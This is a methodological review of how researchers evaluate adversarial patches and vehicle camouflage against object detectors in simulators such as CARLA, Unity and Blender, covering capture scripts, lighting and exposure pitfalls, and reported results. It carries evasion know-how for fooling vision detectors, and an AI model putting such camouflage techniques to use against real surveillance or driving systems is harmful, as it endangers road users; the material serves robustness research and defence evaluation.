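A tester doesn't need a second renderer to add a flat patch. A script places a plain coloured rectangle, usually bright green, in the CARLA scene and saves the image. Later, another program finds the rectangle's four corners, warps the patch to fit them and replaces the green pixels. If a pedestrian stands in front of the rectangle, the pedestrian's pixels aren't green, so the program leaves them alone. Because the patch is an overlay added after rendering, one set of CARLA images can be used for any number of patches.

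Much of this work came out of GARD, a US defence research agency (DARPA) programme on defences against adversarial attacks. Before the field turned to simulation, it had *APRICOT* (2019), a set of over 1,000 photographs of printed patches that 20 volunteers took into real surroundings. Nobody can swap the patch in a finished photograph, so the set can't test an attack that adapts to a defence. Its successor, Dynamic APRICOT (DAPRICOT), solved this with CARLA scenes containing green placeholders where new patches can be inserted. DAPRICOT estimates how the scene's light changes colours and corrects the patch before inserting it (Liu, Singh and colleagues, *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, 2022). Intel Labs and Georgia Tech published their own CARLA collection tools along with their GARD submissions.

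Armory, the programme's software test bed, supplies CARLA datasets for detection, including one with overhead views, and runs standard attacks on them. A patch can lower mAP in several ways, such as hiding objects or causing detections of objects that aren't there, so Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* breaks down the detector's mistakes by type. In one baseline with 20 images and no defence, mAP fell from 0.90 to 0.50. The detector still found 75% of the objects, compared with 94% before the attack, but the number of boxes around nonexistent objects rose from 1 to about 23 per image.

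### Corners, shadows and brightness

Overlays introduce errors of their own, which can be large when the patch is far away. If a patch appears 64 pixels wide and the program puts its two right-hand corners four pixels too far to the left, the pattern shrinks slightly and a green strip covers 6% of the rectangle. The attack may well still work. From four times as far away, the patch is only 16 pixels wide, and the same four-pixel error leaves a quarter of it green. The tester could then report that the attack fails at long range when the overlay caused the failure. Pasting a random pattern at the same corners helps to expose this, because it will have the same green strip.

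Missing shadows usually make a pasted patch easier to notice. Liu and colleagues show three versions of a patch on a shaded pavement. The directly pasted version has no shadow on it and stands out at once. The colour-corrected DAPRICOT version blends in better but still has visible flaws. For the third version, they used CARLA to apply the pattern to a rectangle as a texture before rendering, so the patch got the same shadows and reflections as its surroundings.

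A patch might have dark cells that reflect 20% of the light and bright cells that reflect 90%. In shade with 30% of full sunlight, the cells would reflect 6% and 27% of full sunlight, a difference of 21 points. Pasting the patch directly onto the image keeps the full 70-point difference, more than three times what it should be, which will often make the attack look stronger than it is.

A single brightness correction for the whole patch fixes this example but fails if the edge of a shadow crosses the patch. The correction also has to account for the curve that image files use to store brightness. This curve gives dark tones more of the available values, so 30% of full light is stored as roughly 0.58, and simply multiplying the stored values by 0.3 makes the patch about four times too dark. A pure green rectangle also reflects almost no red or blue light, so it gives little information about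 how the scene would change those colours. A white or grey reference surface is better, and RAUCA uses a white car, which has the same advantage.

Overlays on real photographs raise the same issues. *REAP* (2023) pastes patches onto more than 14,000 traffic signs in street photographs and adjusts each patch for the sign's shape and lighting. Physical tests are needed to measure how much these overlays differ from photographs of printed patches.

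### Making a texture and scoring it

Papers often use the same approximate renderer to make a texture and to test how well it works. Rendering errors while making the texture do limited damage, because a fair test will give the weaker texture a poor score, but errors during testing make the score itself wrong. If one renderer does both, the optimiser can also exploit the renderer's flaws, such as always lighting the car brightly, and the test will count this as success.

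FCA is the clearest case. On its own composites, it lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 86.0% to 34.0%. Zhou and colleagues later rendered FCA's published texture on the car in CARLA. Faster R-CNN's AP was 0.761 for the normal car, 0.652 for a random pattern and 0.654 for FCA. The two tests used different weather and slightly different measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the texture that seemed to hide the car in most of the composites did no better than a random pattern in CARLA. *ACTIVE* includes an example in which the detector misses the FCA car in the original composite but finds it when Unreal renders the same camouflage.

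Light is only one likely reason. In their journal paper, Zhou and colleagues explain that DAS and FCA optimise a small block of colours for each polygon of the mesh, rather than a texture map. These blocks have to be stretched and reshaped into a texture map before a game engine can use them, which changes the optimised pattern. The journal version of RAUCA avoids this step by sending the gradient back to the texture map itself.

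FCA's test of camera angles is even further from the full simulator. Its 4,320 images cover 120 directions, six elevations and six distances, but they come straight from the neural renderer and show the car on a plain background. The attack success rate (ASR), which counts only cars the detector found without camouflage, ranged from 68.6% to 100%. These figures can show from which directions the camouflage is weaker within that renderer, but not how well it would work on a street.

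Suryanto and colleagues made the DTA pattern with their network, then tested it by rendering it in CARLA at 200 places in four towns that the network had not trained on. EfficientDet-D0, the detector they had attacked, scored an AP of 0.98 on the normal car, 0.62 on a random pattern and 0.34 on DTA. YOLOv4 scored 0.76 on DTA and 0.77 on the pattern from Wu and colleagues' search method, which uses no gradient. Only the test in the full simulator showed that a differentiable renderer doesn't guarantee a much stronger attack.

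The same separation is possible for patches. GARD's seventh evaluation scored patches that a program had pasted into CARLA images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) instead rendered patches in CARLA. The published dataset lacked the scene information needed for this, so the researchers first rebuilt 20 similar scenes with green rectangles. They could then put a patch into the simulator, where the weather and nearby objects affected how it looked.

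## 2022–2024: scripts that capture whole datasets

Rendering every texture in the full simulator gives fairer scores, but it takes thousands of images per texture, and the script that captures them can have bugs. For example, if it saves an image before the camera has moved, the detector's score is recorded under the wrong camera angle. Several groups have built CARLA tools to capture the images, all using the same basic loop, which fits on a page of Python.

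### The capture loop

CARLA runs as a server that simulates and renders the town, and the Python script connects to it as a client. By default, the server doesn't wait for the script, and each frame covers as much simulated time as the previous one took to compute. A capture script switches on synchronous mode, so the server waits for the script to call `world.tick()` before it computes the next frame. The script also fixes the time step, which CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* recommends for collecting data. A step of 0.05 seconds gives 20 frames per simulated second, however long they take to render.

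In this pseudocode, the function names are CARLA's own and the plain English stands for a few lines of ordinary code:

```
client = carla.Client("localhost", 2000)
world = client.load_world("Town10HD")

settings = world.get_settings()
settings.synchronous_mode = True
settings.fixed_delta_seconds = 0.05
world.apply_settings(settings)
random.seed(30)
client.get_trafficmanager().set_random_device_seed(30)

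spawn an RGB, a depth and an instance segmentation camera
give each camera its own queue: camera.listen(queue.put)

for spot in places chosen from world.get_map().get_spawn_points():
    car = world.spawn_actor(car_blueprint, spot)
    tick until the car rests on its wheels
    car.set_simulate_physics(False)
    name = the car's entry in world.get_names_of_all_objects()
    for weather in lighting_conditions:
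        world.set_weather(weather)
        tick until the light stops changing
        for texture in [ordinary, random, adversarial]:
            world.apply_color_texture_to_object(
                name, carla.MaterialParameter.Diffuse, texture)
            for pose in camera_positions:
                move every camera: camera.set_transform(pose)
                tick until the picture stops changing
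                frame = world.tick()
                from each queue, take the image numbered frame
                save the images, boxes, pose and settings
    car.destroy()
```

The script sets two random seeds because CARLA's traffic has its own random generator. With the same seeds, a second run should put the same vehicles in the same places.

Loading a map takes longer than moving a camera, so the script runs faster with the map in the outermost loop and the camera in the innermost. It captures all three textures at the same location and under the same lighting, so the control images closely match the attack images. Swapping the texture at every camera position would match them even more closely, but it would take far more swaps.

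CARLA added the texture function in version 0.9.13, and the current *World.h* still contains it. A script that uses it copies the pattern into a `carla.TextureColor` object one pixel at a time. A 2,048 × 2,048-pixel texture needs 4.2 million of these steps, so it makes sense to build each object once, before the loops start.

CARLA's *Change textures through the API* demonstrates the function on a block of flats. The building's name contains "v5" in the text but "v05" in the code, so it is safer to look names up than to type them. A car is harder to repaint than a building because its paint, glass and tyres may be separate materials. Before a long run, the tester can apply a trial texture with a large letter on each panel. One image then shows whether the pattern covers the right parts and whether it is upside down or mirrored. If the function doesn't work on a particular car, the tester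 can use the Unreal editor to prepare a separate vehicle for each texture.

The ordinary paint should go through the same function as the other two textures. Otherwise, the benign control would differ from the attack in how the texture was applied to the car as well as in the pattern. The tutorial explains how to export an object's original texture from the editor, so the script can load it like any other.

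To place the camera, the script needs the car's centre (x₀, y₀, z₀) and its heading h. For a distance d, an azimuth a and an elevation e, the camera's position is:

x = x₀ + d · cos e · cos(h + a)

y = y₀ + d · cos e · sin(h + a)

z = z₀ + d · sin e

A yaw of h + a + 180° and a pitch of −e then point the camera at the car. An azimuth of 0° gives a view of the car's front.

The smallest rectangle around the car's pixels in the segmentation image is its true box. The script can also project the corners of the car's 3D box into the image. CARLA's default camera has a 90° field of view and is 800 pixels wide, so its focal length is 400 pixels (half the width divided by the tangent of 45°). A point X metres ahead and Y metres to the right appears 400 · Y/X pixels to the right of the centre, so a car 4.7 metres long, seen from the side at 40 metres, is about 47 pixels wide. The projected box is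 usually a little bigger than the car, because the corners of a 3D box stick out beyond the bodywork.

Depth images need a lossless format such as PNG because CARLA encodes each distance across the three colour channels, and JPEG compression would change those values.

### Setting the weather and the sun

CARLA's weather is set by 14 numbers. The table lists the nine that matter most here, with their default values in CARLA's current source code and their values in the three weather conditions that Liu and colleagues published with their 2022 dataset framework.

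| Setting | Range | Default | "Sunny" | "Rainy" | "Foggy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sun_altitude_angle` | −90 to 90° | 75 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| `sun_azimuth_angle` | 0 to 360° | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| `cloudiness` | 0 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| `precipitation` | 0 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| `precipitation_deposits` (puddles) | 0 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| `wetness` | 0 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `wind_intensity` | 0 to 100 | 0.35 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
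| `fog_density` | 0 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| `fog_distance` (where fog starts) | 0 m upwards | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The "sunny" condition has the sun only 10 degrees above the horizon, closer to early morning than to noon. "Foggy" differs from it only in the two fog settings, so comparing the two isolates the effect of fog. Besides rain, "rainy" adds cloud, wind and a little fog, and raises the sun by five degrees. If a detector did worse in "rainy" than in "sunny", any of these changes could be the cause.

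The script sets rain and puddles separately, so raising only `precipitation` produces rain falling on a dry road. Any setting the script leaves out takes a default value, not the value from the previous weather, so it is safest to set every number each time.

According to the documentation of Scenic, a language for describing driving scenes, cloud, rain and puddles affect only the RGB camera. The same is true of fog, so the segmentation camera still shows a distant car clearly in dense fog, and the script will label a car that nobody could find in the RGB image. Wind moves the clouds, raindrops and leaves, so they may change position between the benign image and the adversarial one. Setting the wind to zero removes one difference between the two images.

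In the Unreal 5 version, according to a comment in CARLA's weather code, street lamps never received the signal for night, so the developers now send it by another route. This version can also take its ambient light from a panoramic image. This light stays in place through later weather changes until the script clears it or loads another map.

### Tools that package the loop

*CARLA-GEAR*, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues in Pisa (2024), gives the most detailed account of such a tool. Their tool puts patches on billboards and on the backs of trucks. Liu and colleagues' framework can also apply a texture to a 3D object, such as a stop sign or a whole car. *Demo*, which Lan, Choong and colleagues presented at a vehicle security symposium in February 2024, describes CARLA-A3, a tool for testing altered traffic signs.

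| Tool | Inputs | Outputs | Conditions it can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA-GeAR | Three configuration files and, optionally, a patch | Images and labels for four vision tasks; positions of camera and billboard | Town, billboard or truck, camera position, traffic, weather, patch |
| 2022 framework | One configuration file | Colour, depth and segmentation images; boxes, masks and frame order | Weather, sun, traffic, crowds, camera placement and movement, texture |
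| CARLA-A3 | Scenario settings, an attack method and a detector | Rendered signs and robustness scores | Weather and the pattern on the sign |

CARLA-GeAR's four tasks are finding objects in one image, finding them in 3D with a pair of cameras, labelling every pixel by type, and estimating distances from one image. To attack a model, the tool captures 100 training images and 50 validation images of a billboard without a patch. An optimiser overlays a patch on these images, using the saved positions of the camera and the billboard, and adjusts it to increase the model's errors. The tool then loads the finished patch into CARLA, which renders it as part of the scene for the test. The patches in the study measured 3.7 by 7.4 metres and had 150 by 300 pixels, so each pixel was about 2.5 centimetres wide.

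CARLA-GeAR renders each test set of 50 images three times, with the adversarial patch, with a random patch and with no patch. All three versions use the same seed, so the vehicles, pedestrians and camera positions match. The project page offers finished sets for seven networks, covering ten situations. Nine of these use billboards, including three with two billboards at once, and one uses a truck.

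Nesti and colleagues used these sets to test defences, and the results varied widely between situations. Three methods for recognising attacked images did well in most situations but poorly at two of the billboards and behind the truck. They also tried defences that hide or smooth out suspicious parts of an image. For DDRNet, a network that labels every pixel, the patches did little damage in at least six of the ten situations, and the defences made the results worse in those situations. Testing at only one billboard could therefore have made the same defence look useful or harmful, depending on the billboard.

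For ordinary object detection, the patches barely lowered mAP, even though Nesti and colleagues could see their effect in the images. They suspect the labels are the cause, because they are often too detailed and can include partly hidden objects. Suppose 60 of 100 labelled cars are too small or too well hidden for any detector to find. If a patch makes the detector miss 10 of the other 40, recall falls from 40% to 30%. If only those 40 cars were labelled, recall would fall from 100% to 75%.

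They also compared five kinds of weather at three billboards, with the sun in front, to the side or behind. The weather had little effect on the strength of the attack, though the models did slightly worse at sunset even with a random patch. The tests covered only mild weather and left out night, fog, heavy rain and puddles, which were missing from the models' training data. The result therefore doesn't conflict with RAUCA, where training in fog and darkness made a camouflage much stronger.

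Liu and colleagues, at Intel and the research organisation MITRE, designed their framework so that researchers could share a configuration file instead of a large archive of images. Anyone with the file, the framework and the same version of CARLA can render the dataset again, or change one setting and render a variant. The framework can also run several simulations at once in separate containers on different graphics cards.

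Their published example records two pedestrians walking towards each other, in 300 frames at 30 frames per second. They start 20 metres apart and walk at 1.4 and 2 metres per second, and the three cameras stand four metres from their path. With CARLA's default field of view, each camera covers about four metres of the path on either side of its centre. The faster pedestrian would need three seconds to reach that stretch, so about 90 of the 300 frames should show neither of them. Calculating this before a run can avoid many empty images.

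In one experiment, the team optimised a patch on a wall to disrupt a model that tracks pedestrians. A patch made from one video worked mainly for that video. One made from five videos worked better, and one made from ten worked best. In another experiment, a defence removed a patch by masking out the static background. When the team added slight camera jitter, which takes one change in the configuration file, the defence left the patch in place. The team also put an adversarial texture on a Tesla Model 3, and the model classified the car as an orange. All of these are illustrated examples without success rates, so they don't show how often such results occur.

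CARLA-A3 comes from two Fraunhofer institutes and the car-parts maker Continental. Its five modules set up the scene, make the adversarial texture, render it on the sign, run the detector and calculate the scores. In one demonstration, Lan and colleagues repeat the same scene with patches from four attack methods. In another, they repeat it in different weather with a clean stop sign and an adversarial one. Their short paper reports no scores, so it doesn't show which method was strongest or how much the weather mattered. The clean sign is a benign control, but they mention no sign with a random pattern.

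Changing only the patch in a fixed scene later became the basis of larger benchmarks that compare many attacks.

### A plan with 138,240 images per texture

Test sets grew quickly in these years, from Hu's 360 views in 2020 to CNCA's 8,192 images in 2024. A much larger grid appears in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, by a group in Harbin separate from the Intel team. They chose 80 places in several CARLA maps and kept 20 of them for testing. The conditions at each place were:

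| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Overcast or sunny, at noon or at dawn/dusk | 4 |
| Distance | 5 to 40 metres, every 5 metres | 8 |
| Elevation | 0 to 50 degrees, every 10 degrees | 6 |
| Azimuth | All around the car, every 10 degrees | 36 |

Rendering every combination would take 20 × 4 × 8 × 6 × 36 = 138,240 images per texture. The 60 training places would need another 414,720. Liu, Wang and colleagues don't state how many images they rendered, so their test may not have covered the full grid. Later work in game engines often samples only part of such a grid.

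The time needed depends mostly on how many frames the script discards while the picture settles. Here are three estimates, two of which assume that the computer can render 20 frames per second:

| Speed | One texture | Three textures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 frames per second, every frame saved | 1.9 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 20 frames per second, every fifth frame saved | 9.6 hours | 29 hours |
| CARLA-GeAR's average, 50 images in eight minutes | 15 days | 46 days |

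CARLA-GeAR is so much slower partly because it clears the scene and spawns new vehicles and pedestrians for every image. Nesti and colleagues also used an older graphics card, a GTX 1080 Ti. At CARLA's default size of 800 × 600 pixels, the uncompressed colour images for one texture would take up about 265 gigabytes of disk space.

Many positions in the grid are unusable on a city street. If a building stands 12 metres from the side of the car, the low side views from 15 to 40 metres are all behind its front wall. The wall may hide the car, or the camera may see straight through it, because many building models are hollow shells whose walls render only from outside. The script can check the line between the car and the camera with `world.cast_ray`. If it rejects a position, it should skip that position for all three textures. The remaining grid will have fewer distant side views than distant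 front views, so an average over all images will give more weight to the front and rear.

A camera 1.5 metres above the road views another car from an elevation of about nine degrees at a distance of five metres and one degree at 40 metres. Elevations from 20 to 50 degrees are more typical of cameras on buildings or drones, and they make up 92,160 of the 138,240 images. Liu, Wang and colleagues wanted to cover surveillance as well as driving, so these views belong in their test. They found that the ASR stayed fairly high for views of the front, rear and roof but, for most earlier methods, dropped considerably for low views of the side. The average over the grid could therefore make a camouflage look stronger than it would be at a junction, where a driver sees other cars from the side. The paper's plot of the ASR by azimuth and elevation is more informative than the average.

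Their ASR is the share of images in which the camouflage brings the detector's confidence below 50%. They don't say whether they first removed images in which the detector missed the ordinary car. If they didn't, a car hidden behind a wall would count as a success for every camouflage.

The full grid has 384 times as many images as Hu's test set but only two more locations, so the additional images cover camera angles in detail but add little information about other streets. Using more locations and fewer camera positions would better test a general claim about how well a camouflage works. With 12 azimuths, three elevations, four distances and the same four lighting conditions, each location needs 576 images, so the same total of 138,240 images would cover 240 locations.

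### Faults that produce no error message

A script can finish normally and still save images that don't match their labels. Cameras are a common cause because their images usually arrive a couple of frames late, according to CARLA's documentation. If a script moves the camera by 10 degrees per frame and saves the next image in the queue, a two-frame delay shifts every result by 20 degrees. To prevent this, the script can wait for the image whose frame number matches the new frame's number, which `world.tick()` returns. This check wasn't fully reliable before version 0.9.16, which fixed a bug that gave camera images the wrong frame number, time and position, according to CARLA's *Releases*. In older versions, it's worth comparing a few images with their recorded positions.

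To save memory, game engines often show a coarse version of a texture just after the camera moves or a map loads, then replace it with a finer one. An image taken too early shows a blurred pattern, which may make the attack seem weaker than it is. Waiting a fixed number of frames may not be enough on a slower computer. It is safer to compare successive images of the still scene and save one only when they have almost stopped changing.

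Automatic exposure is harder to notice. CARLA's RGB camera adjusts its brightness to the scene by default, as a phone camera does. In the Unreal 5 version, the code in *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp* (2026) makes a new camera adapt at once, so its second image is already settled. According to the file, the camera would otherwise start from a standard exposure and take seconds to adapt. This applies only to a new camera's first images, so an existing camera that jumps from the sunny side of a car to the shaded side may need to adapt again. Five frames at 0.05 seconds each give it only a quarter of a simulated second.

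Even after a longer wait, a pale camouflage close to the camera makes the image brighter, so the camera reduces its exposure and the street behind the car gets darker. The benign and adversarial images then differ in their backgrounds as well as in the car's surface. To prevent this, the tester can set the camera's `exposure_mode` to `manual` and choose one exposure for each lighting condition.

In the Unreal 5 version of CARLA, motion blur depends on exposure. The exposure time is N²/2^EV seconds, where N is the lens's f-number and EV measures how bright the scene is. At f/2 in bright sunshine, with an EV of 15, this is about 0.1 milliseconds. At night it can reach the limit of 20 milliseconds, which is 40% of a 0.05-second time step. If the engine treats a camera's jump to its next position as very fast movement, the first image after the jump may be badly smeared, especially at night.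 To prevent this, the tester has to switch off `carla.Camera.ExposureMotionBlur` before setting `motion_blur_intensity` to zero, because by default this version ignores that value and uses its own.

A script can also label objects that the camera cannot see. CARLA can list the 3D boxes of all objects in the world, including those behind walls, so Nesti and colleagues had to write their own rules to decide which ones were visible. Projection can turn an object behind the camera into a plausible box. In the formula 400 · Y/X, a car ten metres behind the camera and two metres to the right has X = −10 and Y = 2, so its centre lands 80 pixels left of the image's centre, well inside the picture. A script can avoid this by discarding points with a negative X before projection.

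To identify hidden objects, the script can count a car's pixels in the segmentation image and compare that with the count when nothing blocks the view. It could then leave out every car that is less than, say, a quarter visible. The threshold is a matter of judgement, so a published test should report it.

CARLA's `spawn_actor` stops the script with an error if something already occupies the spawn location, but `try_spawn_actor` returns `None`. If the script doesn't check for that, it will capture an empty street, and when the detector correctly finds no car, the result may be counted as a successful attack.

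Two checks catch many of these faults. The first is to subtract the benign image from the adversarial one. The difference should be limited to the car and nearby reflections, so a change across the whole street points to a change in exposure, and a second outline of the car means that the camera has moved. The second check is to capture the benign control twice and score both sets. If the detector's AP differs by two points between the two benign sets, a two-point drop with the camouflage is not evidence that the attack works.

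## Unity and Blender: how many objects, and how much surface they cover

Tests that combine different weather, distances and camera angles usually place one adversarial object in the scene and cover the same part of it with the pattern in every image. Some studies outside CARLA have varied how much of the surface the pattern covers, and their results suggest that its position also matters. The number of objects has been studied much less.

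### Three ways to measure a pattern's size

The size of a pattern can mean the share of the object's surface that it alters, its area in square metres or its area in image pixels. A one-metre square of printed vinyl covers about a fifth of a small car's side but only a few per cent of a lorry trailer's. The detector receives only pixels, and the number that the pattern covers depends on the camera as well as the pattern.

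CARLA's default camera, with its 800-pixel-wide image and 90-degree field of view, has a focal length of 400 pixels. If a flat pattern has an area of A square metres, is d metres away and faces away from the camera by an angle θ, it covers roughly:

pixels ≈ A · cos θ · (400/d)²

A one-metre square seen face-on therefore covers about 40 × 40 pixels at 10 metres and 20 × 20 at 20 metres. Turning it by 60 degrees halves its width in the image and roughly halves its area. The last column of the table assumes the square has a pattern of 16 × 16 coloured cells.

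| Distance | Pixels, face-on | Pixels, turned by 60° | Width of one cell, face-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,600 | 800 | 2.5 pixels |
| 20 m | 400 | 200 | 1.25 pixels |
| 40 m | 100 | 50 | 0.6 pixels |

At 40 metres, neighbouring cells blend together, although the pattern still has the same area in square metres and covers the same share of the car. Many detectors also shrink an image before they process it. If a detector reduces the width from 800 to 640 pixels, the 40 × 40 square becomes 32 × 32, so testers should report the pixel area in the image that the detector processes.

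*AdvScene* (2026), which evaluates patches in realistic scenes, lists pixel resolution, viewing geometry and partial self-occlusion among the direct effects of distance and viewpoint. Wang and colleagues argued that flat patches on cars fail at long distances and when something partly hides the car. The pattern's share of the car's visible surface is therefore a more useful measure than its share of the total surface. A script can measure the visible share by rendering the pattern in a single marker colour, counting the pixels of that colour and dividing by the number of pixels the car fills in the same view.

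### Patterned clothes in 20 virtual scenes

The earliest of these tests used a person instead of a car. In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Lifeng Huang and co-authors built a set of virtual scenes called AttackScenes to test their attack, UPC. They don't name the engine. The set has ten indoor and ten outdoor scenes, each with 18 cameras and three levels of light, which gives 1,080 images per pattern scheme. The team optimised the patterns on 200 images of people and used the virtual scenes only for testing.

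Huang and colleagues put their patterns on three, seven or eight regions of a virtual person's clothes and accessories. As a control, they used natural images as the patterns. The table shows the share of images in which two versions of the detector Faster R-CNN still reported a person with a confidence of at least 0.5. (The paper calls this "average precision", but it is a simple hit rate that ignores the position of the box.)

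| Surface | VGG-16, standing | VGG-16, sitting | ResNet-101, standing | ResNet-101, sitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Natural images | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| UPC, 3 regions | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| UPC, 7 regions | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| UPC, 8 regions | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The team concludes that more patterns fool the detector more often. The eight-region version does fool it more often, but the effect grew very unevenly as regions were added. For the standing person and VGG-16, going from three regions to seven lowered the hit rate by two points, and going from seven to eight lowered it by 30. The position of the last region probably mattered more than the number of regions. The team's maps of the detector's internal activity fit this explanation, because they show that the detector still responded to the face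 or hands when the patterns covered less of the body. The number of regions also doesn't measure the area covered, since a mask and a jacket each count as one.

The sitting person was harder to hide because the pose partly covered the patterns on the clothes. The patterns were on the same share of the surface as before but took up fewer pixels in the camera image.

These figures also depend on the detector. On a walking person, the eight-region pattern made with VGG-16 lowered that detector's hit rate to 0.04, but YOLOv3's was still 0.69.

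### A camouflaged jeep in Unity

In *Learning Coated Adversarial Camouflages for Object Detectors*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a city scene in Unity to test CAC, a camouflage method that makes a detector label a jeep as a person. The camouflage covers the jeep's body but not its windows, wheels or lights.

Faster R-CNN first proposes many regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. If an attack changes the classification of only a few regions, another region may still produce a correct box. CAC therefore attacks the 300 highest-ranked regions together, which worked better than attacking 50. Duan and colleagues optimised the texture with a neural renderer and tested it in Unity, which uses a different renderer.

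For the test, they placed the camera anywhere within half an ellipsoid around the jeep. They rendered 200 images in bright light and 200 in dim light for each of nine surfaces, 3,600 in total. The surfaces included a random texture, the CAMOU pattern and patches from three earlier attacks. A second test kept the camera within 60 degrees of a side view, because the patches' inventors had tested them from limited angles.

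The team pasted the patches on all sides of the jeep to make the comparison fairer. CAC still covered the whole body, so a higher score for CAC could come from its larger area as well as its method. The DAS and FCA camouflages differed in coverage in the same way. To separate the two causes, a tester would have to apply each method to the same parts of the jeep.

The random texture hardly lowered the detectors' AP in Unity. In CARLA, random patterns often caused a considerable share of the drop, so a tester can't assume that a random-texture result from one scene will hold in another.

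The two studies also disagree about the effect of dim light. Duan and colleagues found that most attacks were stronger in it and suggest that the detector is weaker there. Huang and colleagues found that attacks were generally weaker, because the camera records the pattern badly. Both effects can occur together, and which one is larger seems to depend on the detector. With three patterned regions on the standing person, VGG-16's hit rate fell from 0.64 in the dimmest light to 0.18 in the brightest, while ResNet-101's fell only from 0.73 to 0.70. A test that varies the light therefore needs a benign control at each light level.

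### What path tracing adds and what it costs

Blender's path tracer, Cycles, can reproduce soft shadow edges, light from the whole sky and bounced colour. How much this matters depends on the camera's distance. The sun is about half a degree wide, so when it is overhead, the shadow of a car roof 1.5 metres above the ground has a blurred edge about 1.4 centimetres wide. A camera next to the car would record that blur, but an aerial camera whose pixels each span 12.5 centimetres of ground would not, although it would still record how dark the shadow is.

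The noise in a path-traced image falls with the square root of the number of light paths per pixel, so halving the noise takes four times as many paths and roughly four times as long. Blender can also remove noise with a filter, but the filter may smooth away fine parts of an adversarial pattern. The benign and random-texture images need the same settings as the adversarial ones.

Realistic light doesn't replace the benign control either. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on about half a million physically based renders of ordinary 3D objects, none with an adversarial texture. For images that a classifier got right, they searched for a nearby camera position that would make it fail, and found one in 71% of cases, with an average change of only 1.83% in the camera's position. Changing the light instead worked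 in 42% of cases. They were looking for the worst small changes, so a random shift would cause far fewer errors, but the result is a good reason to keep the camera in exactly the same place for every surface.

### Cars seen from above

*Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) tests how much less effective an attack is when the camouflage has to be practical. Blender's Cycles renderer can't supply gradients for the texture, so the researchers made their textures with PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer, and tested them in both PyTorch3D and Blender.

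Yeghiazaryan and colleagues use aerial images 384 pixels wide at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, so each covers ground 48 metres wide. A car 4.7 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills about 540 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, and a one-metre square on its roof fills 64. The researchers consider the roof patches from earlier aerial studies too small to work well at this resolution.

They restricted the textures in three ways. Pixelation limits the pattern to blocks about 15 centimetres wide, which someone could paint or apply as stickers. Masking leaves parts such as the windows unaltered so the car remains drivable. The third restriction limits the number of colours, and the optimiser either chooses them or must use five fixed ones taken from the background images.

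Their score is the effective attack success rate (EASR). It also counts the cars that the detector finds only after the change of texture:

EASR = (cars newly missed − cars newly found) ÷ cars found with the original texture

The table gives the average for three detectors trained on PyTorch3D images.

| Texture | EASR, PyTorch3D | EASR, Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Full surface | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Full surface, blocks | 94.8% | 63.8% |
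| Masked | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Masked, blocks, colours chosen by the optimiser | 68.4% | 42.2% |
| Masked, blocks, five fixed colours | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random, full surface, blocks, five fixed colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |

The blocks weakened the attack only a little because each is slightly wider than one image pixel. A pixel of the texture map is only about one centimetre wide on the roof, so the camera could not have recorded the finer detail. Masking weakened the attack much more, by about 20 points in PyTorch3D and 26 in Blender. As with UPC, the mask changed the position of the pattern as well as its area, since the windscreen and rear window are clearly visible from above.

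The texture with five fixed colours barely worked in PyTorch3D, the renderer used to make it, but did as well as the other masked textures in Blender. This may be partly because the detectors were less reliable on Blender images. Their AP on ordinary cars was over 99% in PyTorch3D and between 79% and 98% in Blender, and the random texture was also more effective in Blender.

That random texture covers the windows, so it isn't a matched control for the masked textures. The paper's supplement has a better comparison, in which both textures cover the full surface with blocks in five fixed colours. In Blender, the optimised texture lowered AP by 48.9 points and the random one by 17.8, so optimisation accounts for nearly two thirds of the drop. In PyTorch3D, the optimised texture lowered AP by 9.6 points, so a tester who used only that renderer might have dismissed the texture.

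The team also changed the cars' shape, pushing the bodywork outwards by up to 40% of the car's width. With its original paint, the deformed car reached an EASR of 89.8% in PyTorch3D and 78.9% in Blender. The paper concludes that changing only the shape is less effective than an unrestricted texture, although it was more effective in Blender. The deformed car also takes up more of the image, so this test changes size and shape together.

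The Blender set has 14,459 images, but only 998 contain vehicles. If each image took ten seconds to render, the full set would take about 40 hours per texture. The images without vehicles look the same whatever the texture, so a tester could render them once and then spend less than three hours on each additional texture.

### Noise added after rendering

*One Noise to Rule Them All* (Ergezer, Duong and colleagues, 2024) used Blender but did not test an adversarial object. The study rendered a baseball, a dining table, a lemon, a shovel and a tractor from ten angles each, then looked for a single noise pattern that would make the classifier MobileNetV2 fail on many views of an object. It used five views to make the noise and the other five to test it.

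Ergezer and colleagues added the noise to the finished image, including the background. When the camera moves around the lemon, the noise stays at the same pixel positions, whereas a pattern on the lemon's skin would turn with the lemon and partly disappear from view. This noise couldn't be printed on a lemon, so the attack is a digital one on rendered images. They also kept the light fixed relative to the camera to avoid shadows, so the test makes little use of a path tracer's capabilities.

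Even as a digital attack, the shared noise had a small advantage at a low noise level. On the test views, the classifier's average score for the correct label was 0.65 without noise. At a noise level of 1, the shared noise lowered it to 0.51, while a standard method that makes separate noise for each training image lowered it to 0.62. At a level of 15, the standard method did better, lowering the score to 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the shared noise. The test set had only 25 images.

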